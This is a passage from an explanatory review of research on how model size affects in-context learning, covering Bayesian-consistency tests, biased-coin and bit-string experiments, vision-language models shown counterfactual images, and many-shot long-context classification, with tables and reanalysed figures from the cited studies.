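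A model without this property can't be doing Bayesian inference on data whose order doesn't matter. Arora and colleagues' law assumes such data, because its formula includes the number of demonstrations but not their order.

Falck and colleagues had several models continue sequences of random zeros and ones. After 50 observed values, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test with written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

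Failures on long continuations are weaker evidence than failures on short ones because, as Falck and colleagues point out, a small chance of error at each step accumulates. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step would make at least one error in 22% of 25-value continuations and 63% of 100-value continuations. The researchers therefore concentrated on short continuations, where the bell-curve results are the strongest evidence against the Bayesian account.

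Larger or newer models were no closer to Bayesian behaviour. On the zeros and ones, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, which did worse than the largest GPT-3. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be responsible.

They also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty fell as they saw more examples. It fell more slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 than in a Bayesian learner, while the largest GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate. The decline could be slower because each new example counts for less than the last. A low but constant K can't explain it, because that would raise the uncertainty without changing how quickly it falls.

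### How much the failures cost

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models fail the exact test but argue that the failures may matter little in practice. They measured how far a model's NLL exceeded that of an ideal Bayesian predictor. With 256 examples of a two-outcome sequence, the excess was 0.020 bits per prediction for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter version. These are about 0.014 and 0.008 nats, which is very small compared with the 0.69 nats for a guess between two equally likely outcomes.

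The larger model's advantage was not consistent. When Chlon and colleagues averaged each model's predictions over different orders of the same examples, the 14-billion-parameter model's excess was higher than the smaller model's with 4 examples (0.019 bits versus 0.011) but lower with 256 (0.001 versus 0.002).

A close match at 256 examples is also weak evidence of Bayesian reasoning, because using the observed frequencies would give almost the same predictions by then. The two methods differ more when there are few examples. With four examples of a four-outcome sequence, both Qwen models were much closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to any outcome that has not yet occurred.

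Chlon and colleagues attribute the order sensitivity to positional encoding, the information about where each token is in the prompt. Small transformers they trained without it gave the same predictions whatever the order of the demonstrations. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, restarting the position count for each demonstration reduced the variation between orders about 21-fold but slightly worsened the predictions.

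Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, object that Falck and colleagues chose relatively artificial tasks. They instead asked Llama 3.1 8B the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't guarantee it. The result is also only weak evidence about learning from examples, because the prompt contained the model's own answers rather than demonstrations from a new task.

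### Do larger models use more of the evidence?

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison across model sizes. It measured how a single clue changed a model's relative probabilities for two statements. In one example, one statement named Jane Austen as the speaker's favourite author, the other named William Shakespeare, and the clue was that the speaker preferred reading "social observers". The study also measured the probability the model assigned to the clue after each statement, because these probabilities determine how far the model's odds should move under Bayes' theorem.

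Across pretrained models from five families, the correlation between actual and expected changes rose strongly with size. A related measure, the slope, is how far the log odds typically moved for each unit of expected change. A perfect Bayesian would have a slope of 1. The slope resembles K, since both scale the effect of evidence on the odds.

| Family | Smaller model | Slope | Larger model | Slope |
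|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 billion | 0.295 | 10.3 billion | 0.352 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 billion | 0.381 | 8.0 billion | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 billion | 0.390 | 14.8 billion | 0.482 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 billion | 0.351 | 1.6 billion | 0.329 |
| Pythia | 0.21 billion | 0.340 | 12.0 billion | 0.396 |

All the models changed their odds by less than half as much as Bayes' theorem required. In four of the five families, the larger model's slope was 16% to 24% higher. If K rose by 20% in the earlier example, the number of shots needed for even odds would fall from 113 to 94. That increase in K would offset a drop in the prior from 1% to 0.4%, but not a drop close to a hundredfold.

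The slope may overstate the effect of size on efficiency. If a small model estimates the clues' probabilities with more random error, its slope will be flatter even if it uses evidence just as well. The experiment also used one clue at a time, so we can't tell from it whether the difference would persist over hundreds of demonstrations. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr had earlier found no improvement in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Imran and colleagues acknowledge this result but suspect it arose because the earlier test measured the size of the errors, which can penalise a model for making more confident predictions.

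## Coin flips and bit strings

Larger models usually start with more knowledge, which makes it hard to tell whether they also learn faster from demonstrations. Two experiments reduce this advantage by using tasks where world knowledge is of little use. In one, a model must estimate how often a biased coin lands on heads. In the other, it must work out a hidden rule that turns one eight-bit string into another. Larger models were no better at estimating the coin's bias, but they needed fewer demonstrations to learn the rules.

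### Showing a model a biased coin

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) put the results of earlier flips into a sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on heads, then on tails, then on". The model's probabilities for the next word give its estimate of the coin's bias. Each flip is a demonstration without an input.

The researchers read these probabilities directly because earlier methods that had a model generate many flips and counted the outcomes were often unreliable. They kept only the probabilities of the two outcomes and rescaled them to sum to 100%. For example, if a model gives "heads" a probability of 30% and "tails" 10%, the rescaled probabilities are 75% and 25%.

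Their score is the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

TVD = ½ × Σ |correct probability − model's probability|

Suppose a coin lands on heads 20% of the time and a model gives heads a probability of 65%. The probabilities differ by 0.45 for both heads and tails, so the TVD is half of 0.90, or 0.45. With only two outcomes, the TVD is the error in the probability of heads. A TVD of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

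Unlike accuracy, TVD penalises overconfidence. Tails is the best guess for every flip of this coin, but a model that gave tails a probability of 100% would have a TVD of 0.20.

### More flips helped, but size did not

Using coin flips doesn't completely remove the effect of prior knowledge, because every model Gupta and colleagues tested initially favoured heads. Models without instruction tuning generally kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, even when the prompt stated the coin's bias in words.

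Flips worked better than the statement. In Llama 3.1 8B, as few as three flips reduced the TVD significantly, and further flips reduced it more. But even after 100 flips, the model did not fully match the coin's bias.

Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of size on Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. With a coin that landed on heads 20% of the time, seeing more flips generally improved the models' predictions, but models of every size performed about equally well. The 12-billion-parameter model did slightly worse overall, with a higher total variation distance (TVD) than the smaller models in most comparisons.

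This comparison of sizes is cleaner than most, but the paper presents it only as plots, so it is hard to tell how much worse the largest model was. The prompts seem to have stated the coin's bias as well as showing flips. This probably made little difference to the comparison, since larger Pythia models were no better at using such statements in a separate test.

A higher TVD doesn't have to mean that a model draws less from each flip. It could also have a prior that is further from the truth or harder to shift. Suppose two models both start by giving heads 70%, but one treats this prior as worth 10 flips and the other as worth 30. If the coin lands on heads exactly 20% of the time, Bayesian updating gives these TVDs:

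| Flips | Prior worth 10 flips | Prior worth 30 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Both columns follow the bounded power law that Anil and colleagues proposed, with an exponent of 1 and n_c equal to the number of flips the prior is worth. The model with the firmer prior seems to learn more slowly, even though both count the flips the same way. Gupta and colleagues found that size barely changed the Pythia models' initial bias, but they did not estimate how firm each model's prior was.

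### Forgetting earlier flips

Models may also fall short after 100 flips because they give less weight to older ones. Gupta and colleagues showed several models 100 flips of a coin whose chance of heads changed from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which counts every flip equally, did not fully explain the models' predictions. A modified version sometimes matched the predictions almost perfectly. It shrinks the weight of all earlier flips by a constant factor with each new flip.

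For Llama 3.1 8B, the best-fitting factor was 0.88, so a flip ten places back counts for 28% as much as the latest one. The flips' combined weight never exceeds that of about eight new flips, however long the prompt. For a coin that lands on heads 20% of the time, an estimate made this way would typically be off by about 10 percentage points, compared with 4 points for an average of 100 equally weighted flips. The learning curve would therefore level off above zero error, however many demonstrations were added.

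Forgetting is useful when a coin's bias changes, so the models might forget less when it stays constant. The factor also varied widely, from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. Gupta and colleagues say instruction-tuned models generally forget faster. This is true of two of the three pairs they list, but in the third, Mistral 7B, instruction tuning raised the factor from 0.69 to 0.91. They list no factors for the Pythia models, so it is unclear whether the largest one did worse because it forgot faster.

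### Coin flips with newer models

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, ran a similar test on seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model received up to 100 flips, one per message, and had to predict the next. The researchers compared its probability of heads with that of an ideal Bayesian who initially considers every bias equally likely:

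probability of heads = (1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of flips)

Larger models distinguished more clearly than smaller ones between coins that landed on heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. But they often overshot, giving probabilities close to 0% or 100%, while smaller models often stayed too close to 50%.

Errors in opposite directions can produce the same score. After 25 heads in 100 flips, the ideal estimate is 25.5%. A model that predicts 46% has adjusted too little to the flips and one that predicts 5% has adjusted too much, but both are off by 20.5 percentage points. A distance measure such as TVD could therefore stay the same as models grow, even if the larger ones respond much more strongly to the flips.

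The way the question was asked may partly explain the overshooting. Samanta and colleagues told the models to answer only "A" or "B", one of which stood for heads. Always choosing the more common side gives the most correct answers on average, so a probability near 0 or 1 is a sensible response to this instruction, though a poor estimate of the coin's bias. The prompts also gave running totals of heads and tails, so the models didn't have to count.

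The format mattered too, especially for small models. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average error of 26.4 percentage points when the flips arrived one per message, but only 15.3 when they arrived in groups of ten. A comparison that used only the first format would have exaggerated the benefit of size.

More recent results also suggest that "act Bayesian" overstates how well models update. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models from several families and release years did not update their probabilities accurately in either of two test environments. Relying on their updates reduced final success rates by at least 30% compared with an ideal procedure. Letting three of the models reason before answering brought their probabilities much closer to the correct ones, so some of the error comes from how a model uses the evidence when answering, not only from its size or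 training.

### Hidden rules for bit strings

Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, gave models a harder problem. They wrote 100 rules that each turn a string of eight bits into another, such as reversing the string or filling it with whichever bit is more common. Thirty rules are single operations and the other 70 combine two. One combination flips every bit and then replaces the left half with zeros, so 01011100 becomes 00000011.

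The language models did far better when a prompt contained actual 0s and 1s, which they had seen in training, so the researchers disguised the bits to prevent models from relying on familiar examples. In every trial, two randomly chosen digits stood for 0 and 1, and a third separated the demonstrations. If 7 stands for 0 and 3 for 1, a demonstration of flipping every bit might be 73733377 followed immediately by 37377733.

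Breslow and colleagues tested five Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all without instruction tuning. They also tested three sizes of Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next letter in DNA sequences. For Evo2, the DNA letters A, C, G and T replaced the digits. An answer counted as correct only if all eight bits were right.

Each prompt contained between 1 and 128 demonstrations, and the test string was never among them. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so the longest prompts gave the answers for half of them.

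### The log-linear fit

Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of shots, so Breslow and colleagues fitted this formula to each model:

accuracy = α₀ + α₁·log(n)

Here α₀ is the predicted accuracy with one shot and α₁ is the rate of improvement. Neither is the exponent α of the power law. If the logarithm is base 2, α₁ is the number of percentage points gained with each doubling of the shots. A straight line would eventually pass 100%, but this isn't a practical problem because one more doubling would use up all the possible strings.

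Breslow and colleagues plot α₀ and α₁ but don't list their values, so the last two columns below come from an ordinary least-squares fit to their published accuracies, four of which appear for each model. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | 1 shot | 8 shots | 32 shots | 128 shots | α₀ | α₁ per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 13.4 | 19.5 | 16.8 | 23.6 | 13.4 | 1.1 |
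| Qwen3 1.7B | 13.1 | 16.4 | 20.4 | 28.5 | 12.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13.5 | 15.4 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 12.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.5 | 19.6 | 27.9 | 32.2 | 12.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 14.0 | 20.6 | 25.5 | 33.8 | 11.7 | 3.1 |
| Evo2 1B | 13.1 | 18.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 | 12.3 | 2.4 |
| Evo2 7B | 14.5 | 22.6 | 29.8 | 41.0 | 12.1 | 3.7 |
| Evo2 40B | 15.0 | 21.6 | 28.9 | 41.1 | 11.9 | 3.8 |

The rate of improvement rose with model size in both families, while α₀ stayed level or fell slightly. All the models started at about the same accuracy, far below 100%, so neither a head start nor a ceiling can explain the difference. The smallest Qwen3 model needed 128 demonstrations to reach 23.6% accuracy, while the largest passed that level between 16 and 32 demonstrations. This is some of the clearest evidence that size can speed up learning itself.

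Model size made a substantial difference only in longer prompts. The largest Qwen3 model was 1.1 percentage points ahead of the smallest at 8 shots, but 10.2 points ahead at 128 shots.

The slight fall in α₀ probably isn't real. The curves for the larger Qwen3 models bend upwards, so a straight line through them starts too low. The largest model's fitted α₀ of 11.7% is the lowest in its family, but its measured one-shot accuracy of 14.0% is the highest.

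Small differences in α₁ also mean little. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 to 4 percentage points, which could easily shift a slope by half a point. The rise from 1.1 to 3.1 across the Qwen3 family is much larger than this, but the gap between the two largest Evo2 models is not.

### Language models and genomic models

The language models gained more from scale than the genomic models did. The largest Qwen3 model is 23 times the size of the smallest, and its α₁ is about 2.7 times as high. The largest Evo2 model is 40 times the size of the smallest, but its α₁ is only about 1.5 times as high, and nearly all of that increase comes between 1 and 7 billion parameters.

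The genomic Evo2 models gained more from each doubling of the demonstrations than Qwen3 language models of similar size. Evo2 7B improved by 3.7 points per doubling, compared with 2.9 for Qwen3 8B. Even the 1-billion-parameter Evo2 gained more per doubling than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

This doesn't mean that genomic models are better learners in general. Evo2 was trained entirely on long sequences of a few repeated letters, which resemble these prompts much more than ordinary text does. Its design also differs, combining attention with layers that process neighbouring letters together. Breslow and colleagues concede that their format may favour Evo2.

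The results on simple rules support this concern. After 128 demonstrations, the largest Qwen3 model copied only 12.5% of strings correctly and never succeeded at flipping every bit, while the largest Evo2 model scored 62.5% on both tasks. The Qwen3 models could copy strings easily when arrows and line breaks separated them. Some of the apparent slow learning was therefore difficulty with an unfamiliar layout, and larger Qwen3 models may simply have handled that layout better.

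The effect of size is also harder to isolate in Evo2 than in Qwen3. All the Qwen3 models trained on 36 trillion tokens, but the larger Evo2 models trained on more data than the smaller ones (1 trillion, 2.4 trillion and 9.3 trillion tokens, in order of size). The 40-billion-parameter Evo2 model barely improved on the 7-billion-parameter one despite having almost four times as much training data.

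Evo2 can learn from demonstrations on a more natural task too. Breslow and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version on identifying promoters, stretches of DNA where cells begin to read a gene. Guessing would score 50%. The model's accuracy rose from 48.2% with one demonstration to 63.6% with 16 and 68.6% with 256. Shuffling the labels of the 16 demonstrations lowered accuracy to 50.2%, so the gain depended on correct labels.

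### Why size helped only with the rules

The most plausible explanation is that a better learner can improve less on the coin task than on the other. Estimating a coin's bias requires little more than counting, and each flip contains little information. Even an ideal learner would typically be off by about 4 percentage points after 100 flips of a coin that lands on heads 20% of the time. If a small model can already keep a rough count, extra parameters help little.

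Demonstrations of a bit-string rule are much more informative, because each one can rule out many other rules. Breslow and colleagues checked how often a wrong answer from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 would have been right under another of the 100 rules that also fitted the demonstrations. Such answers made up 16% of the total with one demonstration but less than 1% with eight. With eight, the demonstrations were usually enough to identify the answer, yet the model was right only 15% of the time. It was limited by its ability to find the rule, which leaves more room for a larger model to do better.

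The scores also differ in that TVD measures how close a model's probabilities are to the correct ones, while accuracy depends only on the answer it chooses. The larger models that overshot in the BayesBench test would score worse on TVD but could still choose the likelier side every time. Breslow and colleagues did not measure the probabilities behind the answers, so a larger Qwen3 model may have been right more often while being badly overconfident.

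Requiring all eight bits to be correct can also magnify small improvements. If a model gets each bit right independently 80% of the time, it gets the whole string right 17% of the time. Raising the accuracy per bit to 87% would almost double the accuracy on whole strings, to 33%. The slopes might therefore look different if the experiment had measured NLL instead of accuracy, and a difference between model sizes could be smaller or larger.

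The age of the models may also explain the difference. Pythia dates from 2023 and Qwen3 from 2025, and newer training might let larger models make better use of demonstrations. To separate the effect of age from that of the task, researchers would have to test the same old and new models on both the coin flips and the bit strings, and score them in the same way.

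## Images that contradict expectations

Another kind of test shows a model an image that contradicts a strong expectation, whereas models had no useful expectations about the bit-string task. For example, when asked how many legs a three-legged peacock has, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) often answers two. Flipped labels create a similar conflict in text, but they teach a rule that is wrong outside the prompt. The peacock's three legs are visible in the image, so the demonstrations only have to get the model to report the number shown.

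*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) shows how strong these expectations can be. Five leading models of the time answered every question about unmodified pictures correctly. When the researchers added an extra leg to pictures of birds and mammals, the models counted the legs correctly 2% of the time on average, and 94% of the wrong answers were the usual number. Two demonstrations, one with a normal animal and one with a five-legged animal, raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 9.5% to 25.3%, but raised o4-mini's only from 0.2% to 1.8%.

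### Five tasks and up to 32 demonstrations

Wang, Wu and colleagues suspected that two demonstrations were too few and that the answers in them were too similar. Their paper, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), tests models with up to 32 demonstrations on five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, saying which way an object faces, and saying where one object is relative to another.

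The main test has 1,160 images. The usual answer is correct for 650 and wrong for the other 510, which show things like a pink raven or a diamond-shaped stop sign. Google's Gemini produced both the ordinary and the altered images, so a model could not tell them apart by style. Two of the researchers checked every image without knowing the intended answer and kept it only if both chose that answer.

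Each prompt contained 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations. As far as possible, every answer appeared equally often and half the demonstrations showed altered images, so a model could not improve just by favouring a common answer. The researchers averaged accuracy over ten sets of demonstrations. They tested Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters.

### Gains on altered images

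Sixteen demonstrations raised the 235-billion-parameter model's accuracy on altered images by 27.2 percentage points and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 15.1. On ordinary images, accuracy hardly changed (+2.9 and −1.6 points). This suggests that the demonstrations did more than teach the answer format, since learning the format would have helped with both kinds of image. The two smaller models in the next table gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on altered images. The table gives the change on altered images, in percentage points, from 0 to 16 shots.

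| Task | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 32 billion | 235 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +11.0 | +8.6 | +32.6 | +29.4 |
| Colour | +0.3 | +6.7 | +15.3 | +18.9 |
| Shape | +2.3 | +4.8 | +12.3 | +15.6 |
| Direction | +8.5 | −11.5 | +21.0 | +39.8 |
| Spatial relation | +1.2 | −3.4 | +5.2 | +12.3 |

Results on the direction images depend most on model size. The same number of demonstrations lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 11.5 points and raised the largest model's by 39.8. However, all the altered direction images show objects facing up or down, and none of the ordinary ones do. A model could therefore improve by learning that "up" and "down" are common answers in this prompt. Wang and colleagues argue that this would have helped models of every size, but larger models might learn the pattern faster.

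Counting is an exception to the trend, since the 32-billion-parameter model gained 3.2 points more than the largest one. That difference is small compared with the standard deviation of the 32-billion-parameter model's overall counting score across sets of demonstrations, which was 14.6 points.

Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy on ordinary counting images fell by 7.0 points at 32 billion parameters and 6.3 at 235 billion. Their other figures for the 32-billion-parameter model suggest that it rose. The model's accuracy increased from 4.2% to 35.8% on altered counting images and from 33.0% to 53.7% on all counting images. With 110 altered and 90 ordinary images, all weighted equally, accuracy on the ordinary images must have risen by about 7 points.

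The headline gains don't quite match the table either. Weighting each task by its number of altered images gives average gains of 22.6 points for the largest model and 17.6 for the 32-billion-parameter one, so the gap between them is 5 points instead of the headline 12. The same calculation gives 4.5 points at 4 billion parameters and 2.2 at 8 billion. The evidence that the two larger models gain more than the two smaller ones is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the order within each pair.

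"Size" is also ambiguous for these models. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the largest model uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, while the 32-billion-parameter model uses all of its parameters. The 2-billion and 4-billion versions have a smaller vision encoder than the others. The vision encoder is the component that turns an image into tokens.

### Smaller models sometimes had less to correct

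A model that is rarely misled can't gain much from corrective demonstrations. The next table compares two sizes of Qwen3-VL on all images in the main test, both ordinary and altered. "Errors removed" is the share of zero-shot errors that 16 demonstrations eliminated.

| Task | 4 billion: accuracy (%) | Errors removed | 32 billion: accuracy (%) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | 30.0 → 36.0 | 9% | 33.0 → 53.7 | 31% |
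| Colour | 86.7 → 88.2 | 11% | 80.8 → 92.3 | 60% |
| Shape | 94.2 → 97.8 | 62% | 87.5 → 97.3 | 78% |
| Direction | 58.3 → 65.6 | 17% | 77.5 → 84.2 | 30% |
| Spatial relation | 60.8 → 60.9 | 0% | 69.2 → 72.2 | 10% |

On shape, the larger model gained more mainly because it started lower, and the two models finished about level. The larger model also started lower on colour, perhaps because larger models have stronger expectations. Vo and colleagues found that the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL gave the usual but wrong answer 68% of the time, compared with 53% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Still, the larger Qwen3-VL model removed a greater share of its errors on all five tasks, so room for improvement doesn't fully explain its advantage.

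### Shuffled labels

Wang and colleagues tested whether models use the content of demonstrations by shuffling the answers so that they no longer matched the images. The images showed simple coloured shapes and symbols, about which a model has no particular expectations. With 32 shuffled demonstrations, the largest model's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, while the 2-billion-parameter model's fell only from 63.7% to 63.4%.

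Which answer went with which image seems to have had almost no effect on the smallest model. This resembles the results with flipped labels in text, where wrong demonstrations often changed large models' answers more than small models'. But this test doesn't show whether the smallest model learned slowly or couldn't keep track of 32 images and their answers.

In another test, on counting, the researchers replaced the animals in the demonstrations with plain shapes. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 32.1% without demonstrations. Demonstrations with shapes raised it to 43.5%, about half the gain from demonstrations with animals, which raised it to 54.4%. Blank images lowered accuracy to 28.4%.

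### What the models attend to

Wang and colleagues also estimated which image tokens represented the object that suggests the usual answer, such as "peacock", and which represented the visible evidence, such as "leg". After 16 demonstrations, attention shifted from the first group to the second in both the 4-billion and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models.

Attention shifted towards the evidence about twice as much in the bigger model, but it shifted away from the misleading tokens slightly more in the smaller one. This makes attention a poor explanation for the difference in their gains.

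Blocking the misleading tokens gives stronger evidence that they cause errors. Without any demonstrations, it raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's counting accuracy from 32.1% to 46.3%, whereas blocking the same number of random tokens lowered it to 28.2%. The model could evidently count some legs that it had been misreporting. The test covered only this model and a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, so it doesn't show whether smaller models have the same hidden ability.

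### Learning speed and available skill

Larger models might gain more because they learn faster from demonstrations or because they have visual skills that smaller models lack. Wang and colleagues describe a model's answer as a mixture of strategies, such as recalling what is usual and looking at the image. If recalling the usual answer always fails on altered images, then

accuracy on altered images = w × s

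Here w is the probability that the model relies on the image, and s, the available skill, is its accuracy when it does. Learning speed is how quickly demonstrations raise w.

Suppose 16 demonstrations raise w from 0.2 to 0.7 in two models. If the first has a skill of 0.9 and the second 0.5, the first gains 45 points and the second 25, although they learn equally fast. A third model with a skill of 0.9 that learns more slowly, with w rising only from 0.2 to about 0.48, would also gain 25 points. With more demonstrations, the third model could reach 90%, but the second could never exceed 50%.

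Demonstrations helped less with counting legs when animals had four or five than when they had fewer. In a separate test with 8 to 16 plain shapes, demonstrations didn't reliably help, and they lowered accuracy for some numbers of shapes. These results support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that demonstrations can bring out a skill a model already has but can't reliably strengthen a weak one.

It is less clear that small models lack the necessary skills. On simple images without demonstrations, the 4-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models both named every colour and shape correctly, and they counted correctly in 88.1% and 93.8% of the images respectively. Vo and colleagues tested a much smaller system, whose language model has 0.5 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier on the output of its vision encoder that could tell four-legged from five-legged animals 95% of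 the time. The complete system did no better than chance, so it wasn't using information that was present in the encoder's output. However, a classifier's success at one distinction doesn't show a general ability to count.

The best evidence for a difference in speed comes from the direction task with simple images. The 4-billion and 32-billion-parameter models started with similar scores, 77.5% and 78.2%. After sixteen demonstrations, the smaller model reached 83.1% and the larger one reached 99.7%. Coloured markers showed the front of each object, and the larger model may have learned this convention faster.

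Another possible explanation for the result of this comparison is that small models handle prompts with many images badly. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, from a newer family, counted simple shapes with 95.0% accuracy without demonstrations but 23.3% with 16 demonstrations. The Qwen3-VL model of the same size fell from 88.1% to 82.1%. A model can learn something from the demonstrations and still lose accuracy because the prompt is longer.

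Testing with more examples would help separate learning speed from skill, because a slow learner should keep improving after a less skilled model has levelled off. The larger Qwen3-VL models were still improving between 16 and 32 shots, and their context windows have room for hundreds. At 256 tokens per image, 300 images would take about 77,000 of the 256,000 tokens that the models accept. However, the main test has only 200 to 240 images per task, so prompts with hundreds of images would use most or all of them.

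### Gain per tenfold increase in examples

An earlier experiment used much longer prompts. Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro up to almost 2,000 labelled images on ten classification datasets. They measured what they call data efficiency, e, by fitting a straight line that starts at the zero-shot score:

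score = zero-shot score + e·log₁₀(n + 1)

The slope e is roughly the percentage points gained per tenfold increase in demonstrations. It was higher for Gemini on eight of the ten datasets. The table gives four examples, with percent accuracy at zero shots and at the best number of shots.

| Task | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o e | Gemini accuracy | Gemini e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin diseases | 34.9 → 53.6 | 5.9 | 33.3 → 56.5 | 6.9 |
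| Land use in satellite images | 55.4 → 84.2 | 19.4 | 36.2 → 74.2 | 20.6 |
| Animals in camera-trap photos | 29.3 → 59.3 | 20.5 | 59.6 → 66.7 | 3.5 |
| Pet breeds | 83.1 → 94.1 | −3.7 | 85.3 → 97.4 | 4.3 |

Skin diseases provide the fairest comparison because the models started with almost the same accuracy. On the camera-trap photos, GPT-4o was nearly six times as efficient but started 30 points lower and never caught up. GPT-4o's efficiency on pet breeds is negative even though its best score is 11 points above its zero-shot score. Its accuracy often dropped sharply with the first demonstrations before recovering, and a straight line fits such a curve poorly.

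These results can't show an effect of size because neither model's size is disclosed. The measure also depends on both learning speed and skill. Demonstrations changed how often the two invented models relied on the image by the same amount, but the measure, calculated from the 0- and 16-shot scores alone, would be about 37 for the model with a skill of 0.9 and 20 for the one with a skill of 0.5.

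## Whether hundreds of examples keep helping

A learning curve can rise over the first demonstrations and then flatten or turn down, and model size might affect where this happens. The image experiments with almost 2,000 demonstrations used models of undisclosed size, but text experiments with equally long prompts have often used models whose sizes are public. In an early example from 2023, Li, Gong and colleagues built EVALM, a language model with a form of attention that needs less computation, in versions with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Performance generally rose with more demonstrations, but both versions are so small by today's standards that the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

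### Up to 2,000 labelled texts

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested five models of about 7 billion parameters: three versions of Llama 2 with different context windows, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models classified short texts from five datasets. Banking-77, for example, contains customers' messages to a bank, with labels such as "lost or stolen card". The researchers drew the demonstrations at random, averaged the results over ten shuffles, and restricted the models' answers to valid labels.

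Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10 to 1,000 raised the accuracy of the Llama 2 version with an 80,000-token window by an average of 36.8 percentage points. The table compares this version with the original Llama 2, whose window holds only 100 to 162 of these demonstrations. The last column gives what Bertsch and colleagues call the saturation point, the smallest tested number of demonstrations at which the long-window version reached 95% of its best accuracy.

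| Dataset | Labels | Best accuracy, original window | Best accuracy, 80,000 tokens | Saturation point (shots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3% | 90.0% | 75 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4% | 77.2% | 500 |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9% | 87.5% | 500 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4% | 88.1% | 750 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9% | 89.3% | 1,000 |

Performance on the two datasets with the most labels gained most from the longer window and leveled off last. One reason is that a short prompt leaves many labels out. If all 151 labels in Clinic-150 are equally common, 50 random demonstrations include about 43 of them, and 500 include about 146.

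The number of labels is only part of the explanation, though. When Bertsch and colleagues removed a random half of the labels from Clinic-150, the long-window model's performance leveled off with 23% of its window filled, instead of 50%. On TREC-fine, the same change delayed the leveling off from 25% to 32%.

Accuracy hardly fell after the curves flattened. With the longest prompts, models scored at most 2.3 points below their best result on any of the five datasets. But Bertsch and colleagues deliberately left out tasks where other researchers had found that long prompts don't reliably help. On those tasks, models scored close to zero or got worse even over the first ten demonstrations.

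### Early flattening in larger models

The five main models are all about the same size, so this experiment can't show whether size changes where a curve flattens. Milios and colleagues reported in 2023 that 7-billion-parameter models stopped improving early on many tasks when the prompt contained demonstrations chosen for their similarity to the question. Bertsch and colleagues argue that this can't be an inherent limit of models that size, because theirs kept improving for much longer.

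The researchers also tested two much stronger models, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on Clinic-150 with 50 to 3,000 demonstrations. Accuracy rose at first but levelled off fairly early. They did not run this test on a smaller Llama 3.1, and the conditions differed from those of the main experiment. They ran each prompt length only once and let the models answer freely, so part of the improvement came from fewer invalid labels.

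Even with a proper comparison, an early saturation point wouldn't show whether a large model learns quickly or slowly. Suppose two models can both reach 90% accuracy, and every 100 shots halve the remaining gap. A model that starts at 50% reaches 95% of its best score, or 85.5% accuracy, after about 315 shots. One that starts at 80% gets there after about 115. The second model saturates sooner only because it starts closer to its limit.

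### Similar examples or a general rule

Bertsch and colleagues think long prompts help mainly because the model can find examples that resemble the new question and use their labels. A longer prompt is more likely to contain a close match. Similarly, a longer series was more likely to contain a close match for the copying procedure that Zhang and Gilpin used.

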